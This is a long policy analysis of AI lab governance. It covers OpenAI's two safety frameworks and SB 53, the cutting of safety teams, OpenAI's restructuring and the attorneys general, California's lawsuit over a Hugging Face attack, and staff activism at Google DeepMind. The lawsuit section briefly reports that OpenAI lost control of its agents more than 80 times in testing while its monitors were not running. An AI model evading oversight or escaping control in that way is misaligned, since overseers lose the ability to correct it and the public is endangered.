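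On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to meet its obligations under SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Preparedness Framework remained in force.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Model at the highest cybersecurity level | "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No automatic halt; no release while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
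| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers significant internal agents and requires safeguards during development at the Critical level | Covers them in some cases, for the risk that they evade oversight |
| Outside experts | OpenAI "will work with" outside testers when it judges this warranted and feasible | OpenAI "may solicit" their input |
| Scale of harm | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
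| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Also nuclear and radiological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control |

Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a "watered-down version" of the older one and doubts that OpenAI will keep the promises the newer one omits. The best evidence for this is that only the older document requires OpenAI to stop developing a model that has the most dangerous cyber capabilities, even though both describe those capabilities in nearly the same words.

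In other respects the newer document is broader, covering smaller disasters and more kinds of risk. OpenAI (2026) also said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The announcement does not mention a vote by the board or the Safety and Security Committee, and the public does not know whether staff objected.

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. On August 7, 2026, it determined that its Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity. It paused much of its work on Astra and paused training on other models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" the framework. The company restarted its largest training run on August 28 and classed Astra as Critical on September 1. According to Not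 For Private Gain, it had still not published a new version of the framework.

OpenAI can argue that the security controls it introduced in August were the safeguards the framework called for. The controls were expensive, with monitoring alone adding about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. But OpenAI decided for itself that it had met a standard it had never written down. A company can change what a framework means in practice without amending it, which avoids the rules for amendments.

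### What SB 53 changes

SB 53's framework rules apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

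The law allows a company to weaken its framework, but requires it to give outsiders the new text and a reason for the change within a month of the decision. Outsiders can then challenge that reason, and the company is legally answerable for any promises that remain in the framework.

This can reward developers for cautious wording more than for cautious AI development. Suppose Tarnbrook, the invented developer, promises eight weeks of testing before every release, and a competitor promises "appropriate testing". If both test for five weeks, only Tarnbrook has clearly broken its framework. Its lawyers will probably suggest the competitor's wording next time, or move the eight-week promise into a separate voluntary policy.

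OpenAI's two documents fit this pattern. OpenAI published the newer framework three months after it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. By then, some critics had claimed that the release broke California's AI safety laws, as Not For Private Gain noted. This timing does not prove a motive, because OpenAI also had two sets of legal rules to satisfy. Anthropic also separates its documents, leaving SB 53's requirements to "separate compliance frameworks".

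There is a reasonable case for keeping voluntary promises separate from legally binding ones. If every voluntary promise carried a legal penalty, companies might make fewer of them, and OpenAI's lawyers might have removed the halt from the Preparedness Framework as well. SB 53 also lists subjects that a framework must cover, including internal use of models, so a developer cannot comply by leaving them out. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. OpenAI could face legal trouble if it claimed to follow its voluntary framework while ignoring it, unless the claim was reasonable and made in good faith.

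On balance, the critics are right about the most important promise, the one to halt development. Keeping it is expensive, so it needs enforcement more than most, but OpenAI left it in the document where enforcement is weakest. The maximum fine is tiny compared with the revenue from a major model. An official finding that a company had broken its own safety rules would hurt more, but a regulator can't make that finding if the framework doesn't contain the rule.

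Lawmakers could fix this by requiring every framework to state which results would make the developer stop. They may get the chance, because in June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would build on SB 53 and other state laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

### Closing and reorganising safety teams

A safety framework also needs people to carry it out, and a chief executive can usually reassign them without telling anyone outside the company. OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in early 2026, less than two years after it closed the Superalignment team.

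Several senior people left OpenAI that summer. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* lists Johannes Heidecke, who led Safety Systems; Josh Achiam, the former head of Mission Alignment; and Chloé Bakalar, reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist. Heidecke announced his departure days before the attack on Hugging Face. The article cautions that people leave companies for many reasons and that nothing shows these three left over a shared disagreement. Still, when experienced safety leaders leave, a company loses people who know what it promised and could notice if it stopped keeping those promises.

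There is less evidence about xAI. Former employees, speaking anonymously, told The Verge in February 2026 that little remained of xAI's safety organisation. Without staffing figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the company had moved safety work to other teams or stopped doing it.

OpenAI has been moving safety staff closer to the people who build its models. A safety researcher on the training team can object while the design is still easy to change, whereas a separate team that first sees a model shortly before release may find problems that began months earlier in training and are now hard to fix. The Hugging Face attack supports the argument for this change, because someone with safety duties on the evaluation team might have noticed that OpenAI's monitors were not running.

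The argument for a separate safety team is that it gives researchers more independence. When a researcher reports to a product manager, their pay and promotion depend on someone with a launch date to meet. Safety work spread across ten product teams can also shrink gradually, as each manager borrows a researcher for something more urgent. No single cut looks serious, and the company can truthfully say that it never closed a safety team.

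Developers can get most of the benefits of both embedded and centralized safety work by placing safety staff in product teams while a separate safety leader decides their pay and assignments. A smaller central team could then recheck the riskiest models with its own computing power. Without the central team, spreading out safety work makes problems easier to notice but harder to escalate.

### Making quiet changes visible or slow

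Companies could protect a safety team by naming it in their safety frameworks. Anthropic promises in its policy to keep a Responsible Scaling Officer, so abolishing the post would require the board's approval and a public amendment. A framework could protect a safety team's size, reporting line and access to test results in the same way.

Advance notice would help more than prompt publication. Anthropic can publish a change on the day it takes effect, and OpenAI can publish a material update to its legal framework up to 30 days afterwards. Either company could promise 30 days' public notice before loosening any rule and still let stricter rules apply at once. If an emergency required a looser rule, the board could approve an exception that expired after a month.

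Readers also need to see exactly what changed. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for several small revisions, which are useful because even a footnote can matter. In May 2025, it amended a footnote to exclude more kinds of insider from the threats its security standard had to withstand. But Anthropic lists no comparison for version 3.0, its largest revision. Marked-up text is hard to follow after a complete rewrite, so a table would be better, listing each old promise and whether the company had kept, weakened, moved or dropped it.

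Boards should vote on any change that weakens a safety framework, and record who dissented and why. At OpenAI, this would move the decision on such changes to the Preparedness Framework from the chief executive to the board. Publishing the votes immediately might make directors less frank, so a company could give the full record to its mission guardian at once and release a summary six months later. Anthropic could publish the trustees' advice in the same way. Directors have more reason to write a dissent if they know it will eventually become public, and executives have more reason to answer it before the vote.

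Safety teams' budgets need protection from gradual cuts. When OpenAI created the Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, said when he resigned that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. A promise like this works better if the board sees how much the team actually receives each quarter and must approve any shortfall. The promise should also be for a share of the company's current computing power, since a fixed amount that looks generous one year can be trivial three years later.

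## Attorneys general and courts: OpenAI's restructuring

Executives can loosen a safety framework on their own authority, but OpenAI's leaders could not remove the company from its nonprofit parent's control without scrutiny from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. They announced a plan to do so in December 2024, abandoned it in May 2025, and completed a more limited restructuring that October after accepting 20 conditions. The attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks those conditions, but they will have more trouble detecting a breach.

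### Who can sue over a charity

The certificate of incorporation that OpenAI's nonprofit adopted in 2020 dedicated its property "irrevocably" to its charitable purposes and barred private individuals from profiting from it, according to the podcast episode *OpenAI*. But a charity has no owners to protect its property, as stockholders could by suing if an ordinary company's directors sold its main business too cheaply. OpenAI's nonprofit exists to benefit all of humanity, and no court could handle lawsuits from everyone.

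State law gives the task to the attorney general instead. In Delaware, where OpenAI registered its nonprofit in 2015, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. California's attorney general is primarily responsible for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. The statute cited in the California Attorney General's memorandum with OpenAI extends that duty to out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California. OpenAI is headquartered in San Francisco, so both attorneys general could act.

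Besides attorneys general, a charity's own directors can usually sue, and California's attorney general can authorise a private person to sue in the state's place. A donor may have a claim if the charity broke a promise to him, which is roughly what Elon Musk alleged. Employees, customers and members of the public normally have to persuade the attorney general to act.

Attorneys general can use this power over charities to oversee a business only to the extent that a charity controls it. When OpenAI's nonprofit managed everything, they could question almost any major decision. Separating the business from the nonprofit would have ended most of that oversight, so the attorneys general were also deciding how much of their own authority to keep. No charity controls Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, so their leaders can restructure without facing this check.

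### From the December plan to the May reversal

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on October 9, 2024, after news reports that OpenAI planned to convert its nonprofit into a for-profit company. Under the plan OpenAI published on December 27, a public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care and education. OpenAI argued that it needed far more capital and that investors providing that much wanted conventional shares.

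Under the plan, the nonprofit would have become a minority stockholder with no special say over safety, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). Press reports valued its proposed stake at about $30 billion, which the group estimated to be 9% to 19% of the company.

Opposition grew in the spring of 2025. In April, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Musk's federal lawsuit, arguing that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission and that OpenAI had relied on that control when recruiting staff. The same month, the Not For Private Gain coalition published an open letter asking both attorneys general to protect the nonprofit's control. Its organisers included Page Hedley, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, and the lawyer Tyler Whitmer. A separate coalition of California nonprofits, EyesOnOpenAI, also pressed the state to act.

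OpenAI reversed course on May 5, announcing that the nonprofit would keep control of the business, which would still become a public benefit corporation. OpenAI said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking with both attorneys general. The campaign continued because the announcement did not specify what "control" would mean and confirmed that OpenAI would remove the caps on investors' profits. Not For Private Gain sent the attorneys general a second letter a week later.

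The two offices then negotiated for almost six months. Jennings hired independent lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to check whether the deal treated the nonprofit fairly. This gave her an advantage over the campaigners, who had to estimate the nonprofit's stake from newspaper reports.

### What outsiders can take credit for

The attorneys general probably did more than anyone else to cause the reversal. Jennings' office says OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by her and her California colleague, Rob Bonta, and OpenAI acknowledged the discussions in its announcement. Either attorney general could have sued to block the plan, and even an unsuccessful lawsuit could have delayed OpenAI's fundraising.

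Both offices began investigating without prompting from the campaign. Jennings' review began six months before the open letter. Bonta said in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had been investigating for a year and a half, which puts the start in the first half of 2024.

Whitmer thinks public advocacy gave the attorneys general the "wind at their back" to take on a wealthy opponent. That is plausible, since elected officials find it easier to confront a major employer when former insiders and respected academics support them. But Whitmer helped run the campaign, so he has a reason to rate its influence highly.

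The campaigners may have had more effect on the final terms than on the reversal. Not For Private Gain found that the October outcome addressed many, though far from all, of the concerns in its second letter. This overlap does not prove influence, because government lawyers studying the same documents could have reached the same conclusions. A draft or letter showing that a particular term came from the campaign would be stronger evidence.

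The former employees' brief is even harder to assess. They wrote it for a judge in a case that the attorneys general had not joined, and Jennings' account of the negotiations does not mention it. The brief did offer testimony about what OpenAI had told its own staff, which outside experts could not provide. Those statements matter in a dispute over whether a charity has kept its promises.

### What OpenAI agreed to

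California signed its memorandum with OpenAI on October 27, 2025, and Delaware issued a statement of no objection the next day. The table lists the main terms that concern governance changes, except the Safety and Security Committee's powers.

| Term | Who could enforce it, and how | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | The Foundation could sue to protect the rights of its Class N shares. An attorney general could sue Foundation directors who neglect or misuse the power | Most Foundation directors also sit on the company's board |
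| The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, or create new shares that vote on directors | The Foundation could ask a court to block or undo a change made without approval | The same overlap between the boards |
| The Foundation gives California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a headquarters outside the state | California could ask a court to stop a deal if the notice is late or incomplete | California gets a warning, with no veto |
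| Within a year, a second director serves only on the Foundation's board | A court could order the Foundation to comply | The Foundation's board chooses the person |
| California can hire experts to review the deals that require 21 days' notice, at the Foundation's expense | California sends the bill and could sue if the Foundation refuses to pay | The money does not cover routine monitoring |
| The company publishes a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year | A court could order publication | The memorandum sets few requirements for the contents |
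| Foundation directors meet California's attorney general twice a year, and senior company staff do so every quarter | A court could order the meetings | Executives largely control what the state hears |

Disputes over the California memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum lists no fines, so the usual remedy would be an order telling OpenAI to do what it promised. Such an order works best for promises with deadlines, because a judge can easily see whether the Foundation has appointed a director. It would be much harder to decide whether directors have used their power to remove colleagues in good faith.

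Suppose the Foundation notifies California's attorney general on March 1 that it intends to accept weaker Class N rights. The attorney general can hire a bank and demand any material facts he is missing. If he objects, he has to go to court before March 22, when the 21-day notice period ends. But if the notice leaves out an important fact, such as a side agreement with an investor, it does not count as filed and the 21 days do not start.

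The attorney general would still have to convince the judge that the change violated the law or the memorandum. Three weeks is little time to analyse a complicated transaction, so the right to paid experts is valuable. He would do well to choose them before any notice arrives.

Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring on condition that OpenAI had given his office all the material facts and that nothing important had changed. If OpenAI had hidden a material fact, California could argue that its agreement no longer applied.

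The Foundation's control is weaker than it first appears, for two reasons. Its board can choose to give up the Class N shares, and its control with them. Investors can also remove directors. Not For Private Gain found that the company's certificate of incorporation lets stockholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote, although stockholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining votes would be needed to pass it. Investors are therefore unlikely to remove much of the board, but they could remove one director whom almost all of them disliked.

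### Whether OpenAI met the October 2026 deadlines

OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano on September 9, 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline for adding a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board. Even *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy page harshly critical of the company, accepts that the appointment satisfied the memorandum, but it objects that only two of the Foundation's eleven directors are now outside the company's board.

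Not For Private Gain found in September that OpenAI had not published the required annual report, and none is known to have appeared since. OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025, so the natural deadline was late October 2026. The memorandum requires reports "at least annually" but gives no date for the first one, so OpenAI might argue that it has until the end of 2026 or later. A delay of a few weeks would do little harm, but never publishing the report would be harmful, because the report is the only one of these terms that requires OpenAI to explain itself to the public.

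For most of the other promises, outsiders can only guess whether OpenAI is keeping them. Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 commitments and marked five as met. It presumed that OpenAI was keeping another eight, such as holding the regular meetings with the attorneys general, because it had no evidence either way. It rated three as possibly broken, including the promise that a majority of the company's directors would be independent. Sam Altman is the only executive on the company's board, but the board decides whether directors with business ties to OpenAI count as independent.

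Bonta and Jennings could answer many of these questions without a lawsuit by publishing a short compliance statement every year that lists the meetings held, the notices received and any term in dispute. The statement would not need to reveal anything about OpenAI's technology, and it would show executives that the attorneys general were keeping track.

### California's lawsuit of November 2026

On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta sued under California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers a community. Neither law requires a charity to control the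 developer, so he could bring similar claims against a developer without one.

California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted one violation by each of the two defendants for 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements, but a court order would probably still matter more than the fines. Any fine on the Foundation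 would also come out of money meant for the public.

The complaint also suggests that the restructuring agreements have not given California the information it needs. OpenAI had promised Bonta's office regular meetings and timely information about its operations, but he alleges that it answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". If he is right, the promise was too vague to help the state investigate a specific failure.

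OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep working constructively with the attorney general. It also said the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

The case is some evidence that Bonta can act independently of the industry, because California's attorney general has reasons to go easy on OpenAI. California took in $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI's first promise in the 2025 memorandum is to keep its headquarters in California. However, Bonta sued four months after the attack, so the lawsuit can only prevent later attacks.

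### What Musk's lawsuit decided

Musk sued long before the restructuring was complete. He claimed that he had given OpenAI tens of millions of dollars on the understanding that it would remain a charity, and that its leaders betrayed that purpose by building a business to enrich themselves and their investors. A federal jury ruled against him on May 18, 2026, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026).

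The verdict rejected only one donor's claims. A donor can lose for reasons that apply only to him, such as suing too late or failing to prove what the charity promised. The jury did not have to decide whether the October 2025 terms gave the nonprofit a fair share of the company, or whether OpenAI has kept its promises to the two states. Those questions are mainly for the attorneys general to decide, and they were not parties to the case. The California memorandum states that its terms do not determine anyone's rights in other litigation, so the settlement could not end Musk's lawsuit and his defeat does not release OpenAI from the settlement.

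Musk's case also shows why states restrict who can sue over a charity. As a competitor, he would have gained commercially from any ruling that slowed OpenAI down. This does not make his claims false, but it gave OpenAI an easy reply and made it harder for the public to tell whether he was defending the charity or fighting a rival.

Even so, the lawsuit forced OpenAI to disclose more than the restructuring agreements have. Zico Kolter's account of two formal delays to model releases came from the trial, as did much of the testimony about Altman's dismissal in 2023. *OpenAI Report Card* also draws on the lawsuit to criticize a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares in Cerebras, and OpenAI signed the contract about two months after the memorandum. The attorneys general can use such evidence at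 no cost.

### Suits by stockholders

Stockholders who meet the 2% ownership threshold can sue a public benefit corporation's directors to enforce their duty to balance profit, the public benefit and the interests of the people affected. They sue on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company. A stockholder worried about safety would therefore find a court order more useful than damages.

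At OpenAI, the stockholders who can sue today are the least likely to do so. The Foundation owns 26%, but it can replace the directors without going to court. Microsoft owns about the same share and earns money when OpenAI releases models quickly. Employees who wanted to sue would have to pool shares worth billions of dollars.

The Drakes Landing ruling on MPower shows how such a case can fail before the plaintiffs see any internal documents. The plaintiffs conceded that the directors on the committee were independent. Some of their allegations were useful, including that both the company's lawyers and its chief executive had recommended a stockholder vote that never took place. But they waited until a later brief, when it was too late to add the claim, to argue that the directors had not balanced the three interests at all, and they gave no facts to support it. The judge dismissed the case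 permanently, according to Morrison Foerster.

Stockholders suing over safety should first use their right to inspect company records, then state in the complaint which warnings the directors received, which tests they skipped and whom the decision endangered. A general claim that the board put profit first would probably fail in the same way.

OpenAI's stockholders might be able to argue, as MPower's could not, that directors who weighed profit against safety lose Delaware's protection for informed and disinterested directors. That protection covers decisions that balance the three interests, but OpenAI's mission-only rule forbids such balancing on safety and security. The directors would answer that they considered only the mission and judged the risk differently, and a court would usually hesitate to second-guess them.

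Conflicts of interest are easier to prove. A director who owns part of a supplier has a personal interest in that supplier's contract, and the law gives less protection to decisions made by interested directors. A lawsuit over the Cerebras contract is therefore more likely to succeed than one over a decision to shorten safety testing, even though the testing decision may be far more dangerous.

### Gain or loss for the public

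Supporters and critics of the settlement often judge it against different baselines. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain called the outcome a "substantial improvement", comparing it with OpenAI's plan of December 2024. In September 2026, it called the outcome "a major loss for the public", comparing it with the structure OpenAI had before the restructuring.

| | Old structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
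|---|---|---|---|
| When the mission comes before profit | On every decision | Never | On safety and security decisions |
| The nonprofit's control | Managed the whole business | Only a minority stockholder's vote | Appoints the directors and can veto on safety and security |
| Attorneys general's oversight | The whole business, through the nonprofit | Almost none | The Foundation's powers and the agreed conditions |
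| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | No special role for the nonprofit | The company can sell it, subject to the safety veto |
| The nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the investors' caps | Roughly 9–19%, without those profits | 26% and a warrant, without those profits |

The attorneys general emphasise what they preserved. Jennings' office says that safety and the nonprofit's mission will come first throughout OpenAI, and Bonta says that the concessions ensure charitable assets go to their intended purpose. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* describes the Foundation as controlling the business and keeping its mission at the center. The Foundation's assets reached $167 billion by December 2026, making it the largest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

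Critics reply that the money cannot replace what the nonprofit gave up. The old structure reserved AGI for the nonprofit, which could have refused to sell it if that was best for humanity. Now Microsoft can commercialise it until 2032. The warrant will give the Foundation more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which requires growth of about 17% a year. Not For Private Gain warns that the prospect of those shares could make the Foundation reluctant to slow the company down.

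The critics are right that the nonprofit lost legal power, but its old power was weaker in practice than in law. Its directors had full control in November 2023 and still could not make their dismissal of Altman last. A narrower veto that staff and investors accept may restrain a chief executive more than full control that they don't respect. On that view, the settlement gave up rights the nonprofit would have struggled to use and kept the one that matters most for safety.

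The attorneys general could still have asked for more just before the restructuring, when they had the most leverage because OpenAI needed them not to object. They could have demanded a right to approve changes to the Foundation's control, not just to be notified of them, and required that most Foundation directors not sit on the company's board. OpenAI might have refused, but neither term would have directly cost investors money.

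### Whether a stock-market listing could reopen the settlement

OpenAI was preparing for a public offering in October 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Jesse Fried has suggested that the company may ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if investors balk at its structure. Unless the Foundation agrees otherwise, new investors' shares would carry no vote on who joins the board. These investors could remove a director only with a two-thirds majority, and the Foundation could then choose the replacement.

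Fried told Gioino that the Foundation's directors are no more constrained than the old board was in 2023, and that a future board could do investors serious harm. Not For Private Gain's concern is almost the opposite, that the directors will not use the power they have. Both could be right, because Fried is looking decades ahead while the campaigners are judging the current directors, whom Fried also expects to be cautious.

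Anthropic's listing weakens the case for reopening the agreement. Public investors bought its shares in November 2026 even though a trust elects most of its board, which suggests that investors will accept a body that protects a company's mission if the business is growing fast enough. But Anthropic's investors have a possible, though difficult, way to end the trust, and OpenAI's investors have no equivalent.

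OpenAI could also gain from listing its shares without changing the agreement, but its directors would face more lawsuits. Once the shares trade on an exchange, a group of stockholders who together own $2 million of them could sue over the board's duties. A few employees or a small fund concerned about safety could meet that threshold.

A request to modify the agreement would give the attorneys general back much of the leverage they had in 2025. OpenAI cannot end California's memorandum alone, and few investors would want to buy into a company while two states were disputing who controls it. Bonta and Jennings, or their successors, should not give up the Foundation's power to appoint directors just to raise the share price. If they consider smaller changes, they could ask in return for a fixed date and required contents for the annual report, staff who work only for the Safety and Security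 Committee, and a rule that the Foundation cannot surrender control without the states' consent.

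## Collective pressure from staff

Employees can put pressure on any AI developer because its leaders cannot yet build a model without them, whereas the attorneys general could restrain OpenAI's leaders because a charity controlled the company. Employees need no legal authority, but enough of them must be willing to refuse work or leave. Staff often disagree about what to demand, and they can also use their pressure to support a leader, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023 when they threatened to leave unless the chief executive returned.

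### Where the leverage comes from

AI researchers are scarce and slow to replace. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind worries so much about people leaving that it has had no layoffs in years. The technology also changes so fast that a new hire may finish learning to work on a model the company has already replaced. Steinhorn's sources support a union at DeepMind, so they have a reason to stress their own importance.

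A few employees have far more leverage than the rest. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who campaigned inside DeepMind against military contracts, judged that Google would not care if 100 research engineers quit. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he says he looked instead for about ten people the company could hardly replace, then focused on just one, chief scientist Jeff Dean.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that AI companies fear their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and recruit talent. A public resignation can therefore hurt a company even if the person who leaves is easy to replace.

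A simple calculation shows how long a walkout could delay a model. Suppose Tarnbrook, the invented developer, has 40 people training its next model and six months of work left, and 12 of them, or 30%, resign on the same day. If a team has T months of work left and loses a share s of its output, the delay in months is T × s ÷ (1 − s). The numbers below are only an illustration.

| Assumption | Calculation | Delay |
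|---|---|---|
| All 40 people contribute equally, and Tarnbrook hires nobody | 6 × 0.3 ÷ 0.7 | 2.6 months |
| All contribute equally, and 12 equally good replacements start after four months | 4 × 0.3 | 1.2 months |
| The 12 who leave did 60% of the work, and Tarnbrook hires nobody | 6 × 0.6 ÷ 0.4 | 9 months |

Who leaves can therefore matter more than how many leave. The calculation leaves out the benefit to competitors, who may hire the 12 and learn from them. It also assumes the 12 will carry out their threat, but a chief executive will take it less seriously if he thinks most of them are bluffing.

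### What weakens it

Developers pay staff partly in shares that vest over several years, and employees who leave early lose the shares they haven't yet earned. An employee with a large grant about to vest therefore has a good reason to postpone a protest until it does. At a private company, staff can usually sell even their vested shares only when management arranges a sale, so a chief executive can influence when they get their money. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 should weaken that influence, because employees can sell on the stock market once any initial restrictions end.

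Contracts can also make it harder to leave. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes clauses that kept some DeepMind staff out of the industry for up to a year. These clauses also stop a competitor from hiring a whole team at once, as Microsoft offered to do in 2023. California generally does not enforce noncompetes, so staff in London are more likely to be bound by them than colleagues in San Francisco.

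Staff are rarely as united as OpenAI's were in 2023. About 200 people signed a 2024 letter asking DeepMind to drop military contracts, and Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts* put them at 5% of the laboratory's staff. Activists also disagree about which danger matters most. HR News' *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* reports that Sofia Liguori, who resigned from DeepMind in October 2026 over its military work, thinks attention to "rogue" models lets leaders avoid responsibility for decisions they are making now. Many safety researchers would consider rogue models the greater danger.

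Fear of competitors may be the hardest obstacle. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would be better off if both held back but neither wants to hold back alone. An employee who thinks her company is more careful than its competitors may worry that slowing it down would only help those competitors.

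In early 2026, the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models, with no separate ban on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", to counter this pressure, which they said "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). The letter showed employees where their colleagues stood, but it could not bind their employers. OpenAI soon announced a deal with the Pentagon, and Google signed one in April.

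### Five forms of action

| Form | Cost to the worker | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Internal objection | Time, and some risk to a career | Google never answered Turner's detailed alternative to the Pentagon deal |
| Open letter | Low for each signatory if many sign, higher for the organisers | Helped to end Google's work on Project Maven in 2018, but did not stop the 2026 Pentagon deal |
| Refusal of work | Discipline or dismissal | DeepMind staff have discussed "research strikes" but not held one |
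| Joint resignation | Salary, unvested shares and perhaps a year out of the industry | The threat alone brought back OpenAI's chief executive in 2023 |
| Union recognition | Little for each member, but months or years of organising | Google refused to recognise a union voluntarily, and DeepMind staff were due to vote |

Staff can lose their jobs over even the easiest of these actions. Foxglove's *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026) describes a legal claim by a DeepMind engineer who says Google unlawfully dismissed them for raising concerns through internal forums, email and flyers. Google disputes the claim.

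### Project Maven and the pledge that lapsed

In 2018, Google's staff learned that the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands signed a petition and several resigned. Google left the project in 2019. It also promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, according to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*.

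The protest very probably caused both decisions, since Google had taken on the work willingly and its new promise answered the staff's objection. But the Pentagon continued the project without Google, and Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* notes that the US has reportedly used Maven to choose targets in the Iran war.

Google removed the promise in February 2025. Like a safety framework, it was a company policy that management could rewrite without asking the people who had fought for it. DeepMind's founders had apparently obtained a stronger commitment. Turner, in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, quotes co-founder Demis Hassabis as saying that the 2014 agreement to sell the company to Google ruled out military use of its technology. That commitment did not hold either. A promise in a contract is more secure than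 one on a website only if somebody independent of the company can enforce it.

### Google DeepMind in 2026

Turner tried most of the available internal routes. In February, he posted in a DeepMind discussion channel that Google should stand with Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms. More than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart, and he contacted them privately. He and a few friends collected about 250 signatures in a day or two on a petition asking Dean to stop any deal without firm limits. He also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language that Google could have offered instead. Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, passed it to senior policy staff, who never replied to Turner.

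Google signed the deal in April, and Turner resigned in June. He thinks he may have made the Pentagon hesitate but does not claim to have changed the outcome. He also warns that readers cannot verify his descriptions of private conversations. According to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*, Google has said its agreements include conditions on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but staff who left call those limits weak.

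More than 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the deal (Fortune, 2026), but Google kept the deal. Several things had changed since Maven. Far fewer people signed this time, and OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar contracts, so Google would have lost business by refusing, without depriving the Pentagon of AI. The government had also labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" as punishment for refusing. And in 2024 Google had fired 28 employees who had demonstrated against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with Israel, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026).

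Staff in London then turned to a union. In May, DeepMind employees who belonged to the Communication Workers Union voted by 98% to seek recognition. Only union members voted, though the union hoped to represent 1,000 or more people. The members want an independent ethics body, the return of the old promise on weapons, and a right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Google rejected voluntary recognition but agreed to talks through a state-backed conciliation service. If the talks failed, the union could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can order an employer to recognise a union, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026).

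That process can be slow. The same union applied in May 2025 to represent staff at an Apple shop in Cambridge, and the Central Arbitration Committee rejected the application more than a year later (*Recognition Decision*, 2026). Steinhorn wrote in December 2026 that about 1,200 DeepMind employees were due to vote.

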